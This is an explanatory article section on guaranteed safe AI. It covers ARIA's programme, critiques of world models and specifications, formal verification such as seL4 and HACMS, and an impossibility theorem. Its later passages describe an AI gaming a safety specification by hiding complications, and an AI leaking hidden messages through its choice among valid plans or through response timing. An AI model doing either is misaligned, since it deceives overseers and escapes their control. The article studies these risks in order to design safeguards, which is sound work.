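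That requirement fits in one sentence, which is rare for a large system. Ammann concedes that writing the right specification for real software and identifying the assumptions behind a proof are still hard. ARIA therefore planned to have outsiders attack the verified programs. The teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a program, an independent team spends one week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

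The call offered £20m, and ARIA later funded eight projects with £22m. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the call, the first projects were due to start in September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027. In November 2026, ARIA's main programme page reported no results from them yet.

### Results so far

The tooling strand has the most projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 on theory alone, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least seven had closed by September 2026 and at least eleven were still active. Together they were supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. In May 2026 Ammann still described this as an aim of the programme.

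Parts of the theory have been published. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a funded project. This kind of work could let engineers verify a large system piece by piece. But the doubt in the original thesis was whether experts without mathematical training could specify safety in their own fields. Neither the theory papers nor the new thesis reports a trial of this.

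Among the applications teams, ARIA highlights SAILS, which is led by the start-up HASH and studies pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved and identified the most promising uses for verified AI. This is evidence that formal models can describe part of such a business, and that some companies are interested enough to work with the team. ARIA does not report a verified controller, a measured safety bound or a system in everyday use, so the claim that organisations would adopt such AI remains untested.

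The programme did not test the machine-learning claim either, because ARIA cancelled the award before choosing a team to train the controller. ARIA did so because it expected others to develop the skills, not because an experiment had failed, so the cancellation is little evidence of whether a provably safe controller could have matched an ordinary one.

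## Whether such guarantees are feasible: the skeptics and the replies

ARIA's change of plan left open whether anyone can prove useful things about an AI system that acts in the physical world. Skeptics had raised this doubt within months of the 2024 position paper. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, answered them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She considers the most substantial critiques to be Andrew Dickson's essay and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on random inputs. In his talk, he calls formal verification an important part of a portfolio but objects to exaggerated claims for it.

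Some of the criticism concerns an earlier, bolder proposal from 2023, in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI. Both later co-wrote the 2024 position paper. Dickson objects that advocates expect proofs of a zero failure rate for AI in the physical world. That describes the 2023 proposal much better than the 2024 paper, which also accepts an upper limit on the probability of failure. But a limit above zero may not be enough. If a DNA synthesiser had a 1% chance of making a dangerous virus at each attempt, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

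### Whether anyone can write the world model

Dickson's main objection is that a proof about a mathematical model does not rule out harm in the real world. Biology and human behaviour have no complete set of rules for a prover to work with, and engineers rarely know the starting conditions in enough detail. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to exclude bugs in the onboard software. Nobody proved anything about the physical landing on Mars, and a defective transistor could still have caused a failure. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about the position paper, arguing that anyone who verifies a system against a world model still has to show that the model matches reality.

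Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids assumptions. But a test on the real system can reveal an effect that nobody thought to include in the model, and that a proof about the model would therefore miss.

They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models should be possible wherever AI is dangerous. This argument seems weaker, because a dangerous AI needs to predict only the effects of the plan it has chosen, while the world model has to cover every relevant effect of every action the AI is allowed to take. People might also be unable to understand such a model. The paper itself expresses doubt that a model of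 human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and suggests listing a range of possible behaviours instead.

Ammann uses this idea to answer the point about starting conditions. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and that is enough if the equipment fails only at 60. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes every outcome that can happen and perhaps some that can't.

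The difficulty is keeping the model informative. If it allows anything to happen, it is sound, but no action is provably safe in it. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that drafted the position paper, commented on Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that sound models could also be informative enough. Ammann's example does not refute him. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but a guarantee would need a certified limit on the simulation's error, and Ammann acknowledges that it had none.

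DNA synthesis is a harder case. Hatfield-Dodds understands the 2023 proposal to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had meant something much simpler, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the machine provably makes nothing else. This seems feasible, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. But the position paper, which Omohundro also co-wrote, includes the ambitious version too, in which an AI uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully to that version.

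Ammann suggests a way to do it without simulating a human body. For each protein that a virus codes for and each protein on the surface of human cells, a program would check whether the pair could let the virus into the cell. Each calculation covers a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a model meant to be cautious. This shows how a crude model might still be sound, but it covers only one route to harm. The position paper's specification also mentions toxic chemicals, and a toxin need not enter a cell the way a virus does. Ammann grants that the full plan is too hard for current capabilities.

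The two sides disagree less about where the approach applies. Ammann recommends it for fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. The position paper had gone further, with examples including household robots and an AI that designs geoengineering to stabilise the climate. Omohundro goes further still, arguing that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. His claim is hard to reconcile with Ammann's view that natural language is too open to specify.

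Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood fields when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and to powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. The complaint is fair, but Ammann partly answers it by arguing that verified software, power and water systems would limit the damage a rogue AI could do, even if nobody had a guarantee for the AI itself.

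Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the position paper was less than a year old, and said ARIA's projects were among the tests to wait for. Nearly two years later, ARIA has not reported a verified controller for any physical system.

### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for a world model that is sometimes wrong, by giving a lower limit of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability that a verified policy stays safe for *n* steps. The table shows this limit for 1,000 steps and for a controller that takes one step per second for a day.

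| Chance of a model error per step (ε) | 1,000 steps | 86,400 steps (one day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.92 |

Over a year, even the last row's lower limit on the probability of safety falls to practically zero, which is too low to guarantee anything. The real probability may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm.

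The formula holds only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step, given that all earlier steps went well. If ε is only the average chance of an error at each step, and errors can depend on each other in any way, the lower bound on the chance of no errors is 1 − nε. With ε at 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this gives zero instead of 0.37.

The paper also does not explain how to find ε. To be 95% confident that ε is below one in a million, an engineer would need to observe about three million independent steps without an error, in conditions like those the system will meet later. This is the same kind of evidence as an autonomous car's test record, and it has the same weakness. A model built from well-tested physics may justify more confidence than the observations alone, but a model of a hospital or a market probably does not.

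Dickson expects guarantees to hold only over short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough, because the verifier only has to show every few steps that a backup controller could still make the system safe. This makes each proof easier, but the model can still be wrong at any step, so the design also depends on its monitors.

Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors, but he thinks they would be pointless if anyone had a real guarantee. That seems too strict, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor checks whether that model still holds. But a monitor can help only if an error shows up in the data while recovery is still possible. A grid operator may have time to disconnect a faulty controller, but nobody can recall a virus after its release.

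### Whether anyone can specify harm

The position paper acknowledges this difficulty almost as bluntly as its critics do. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about borderline cases.

A measurable substitute for harm creates a different problem, because a measure tends to become less reliable once somebody makes it a target (Goodhart's law). Suppose a hospital requires its AI to keep the number of recorded complications low. In ordinary use, fewer recorded complications mean healthier patients. But an AI that searches hard enough might also lower the number by turning away the sickest patients or leaving complications unrecorded. It would then meet the specification, and a correct proof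 would confirm this. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at optimising.

Ammann would specify less, for example by listing states that a power grid must never enter, such as an overloaded line, without defining harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a requirement for a whole system can be easier to write than requirements for its parts. Engineers can state mathematically that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. AI can also help by generating cases in which a proposed rule has surprising consequences, and people can audit the result.

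These replies work for narrow tasks but do not provide a general definition of harm, and on this point Bengio has moved towards the skeptics. He was a core author of the position paper, but his 2026 approach does without a formula for harm and therefore without the formal proof.

Another worry is that a capable AI could hide a message or some other harmful effect in a plan that meets every written rule. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the plan is the only one that solves the task. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But few practical tasks have a single solution. If 1,024 grid schedules all meet the requirements, the choice among them can convey ten bits. Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits where proving uniqueness is impractical. A commenter on her post noted that the AI might also send information through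 the time it takes to answer.

### What verification has achieved

Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Simplifying the arithmetic does not help, because computers round numbers, so a proof about exact numbers may not apply to the program that runs. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but reply that guaranteed safe AI does not need proofs about such a network, because a gatekeeper checks what the network proposes. This answers the objection when the output is a program or a control plan, which a verifier can examine before it takes effect, but not when the output is ordinary conversation.

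Before AI could write proofs, verifying important software was possible but took a great deal of work. The best-known example is the operating-system core seL4. Its developers, Trustworthy Systems, say it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They verified 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the system. The proof has 200,000 lines, or about 27 for every verified line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the design and a good deal of new research.

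The US military research agency DARPA then used verified software in vehicles in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a team of professional hackers first attacked an ordinary quadcopter. They connected to it in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

Researchers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it had no memory errors and would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The hackers got six weeks with the new version, its source code and its design documents, and failed to break in. They were not allowed to touch the quadcopter or attack its hardware, and radio jamming could still cut it off from its operator.

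DARPA next tested the methods on a much larger helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird. During a flight in February 2017, malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked its mission computer. A safety pilot was on board but did not touch the controls, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers. The attack took over some subsystems without affecting safe flight, because seL4 isolated them from the critical ones.

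*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* cites HACMS as flight software that expert attackers could not break. The developers more cautiously write that much of the software on the vehicles was unverified and that their tools did not yet provide an overall proof of security. Their result is encouraging for guaranteed safe AI because it shows that proofs about a few critical parts can protect a large system. But the proven properties all concern software and messages, not wind, other aircraft or the people below.

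AI has since removed much of the labour. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the best score on miniF2F, a test of automated theorem proving, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in the language Lean, and AI systems have gone much further since. Kim and colleagues' AI agent proved translations from C to Rust correct for a few dollars each, although the programs were tiny compared with seL4. Still, the expense of writing proofs is now a poor reason to doubt that verified software can become widespread.

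### Finding a proof and knowing what it proves

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but he argued that the earlier steps, modelling and specification, are harder. If only a superintelligent AI could do those, he said, the help would come too late. Ammann replied that AI assistants would soon help people write models too, much as they already helped programmers. Both forecasts have some support. AI now drafts specifications as well as proofs, but, as Ammann concedes, getting a specification right for real software is still hard.

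This gap will probably last, because a program can check a proof but can't confirm that a specification expresses what people want. People haven't written down what they want in any other exact form that a program could compare with the specification, so they have to read it and think about what it leaves out. AI can suggest omissions, but someone still has to decide whether they matter.

HACMS shows how a correct proof can leave out a hazard. Fisher and colleagues report a proof that the quadcopter's motor controller will eventually act on every authorised, well-formed message that reaches the aircraft. This guarantee prevents the software from ignoring its legitimate operator, but taken literally, it also requires the quadcopter to obey an authorised command that would make it crash. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not address how apparently harmless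 commands could lead to failures.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it could have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof certificate to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. This would reveal whether someone had swapped the certificate or the software, but people would still have to trust the hardware. HACMS assumed that its hardware was correct, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the equipment. Rival states that wanted to rely on each other's proofs would therefore need to inspect each other's chips too.

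### An impossibility result

In a more recent critique, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, under their strict definitions, no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

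Their proof adapts results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. In the simplest case, an AI system is used to determine whether programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program that runs the system on the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops at once after any other answer. A safe system can never answer "it stops", because the program would then run forever and the answer would be false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this, but the system cannot give that answer. Training a new version to handle this program does not help, because the same trick works against the new version. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that only have to estimate probabilities to within 0.25.

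The theorem hardly affects guaranteed safe AI. A verifier may fail to approve a safe plan, in which case the gatekeeper blocks the plan or hands over to the backup controller. This reduces performance, but the theorem is no reason to think it makes the system unsafe. Engineers also do not need a verifier that can check every program, since they can choose to build programs that it can check.

The theorem also defines safety differently, as never making false claims, whereas a safety specification concerns a system's effects. An AI could help somebody build a weapon by telling only the truth. The theorem does rule out a system that people accept as never wrong and that can also solve every problem they can provably solve. Panigrahy and Sharan themselves write that a system subject to this limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.
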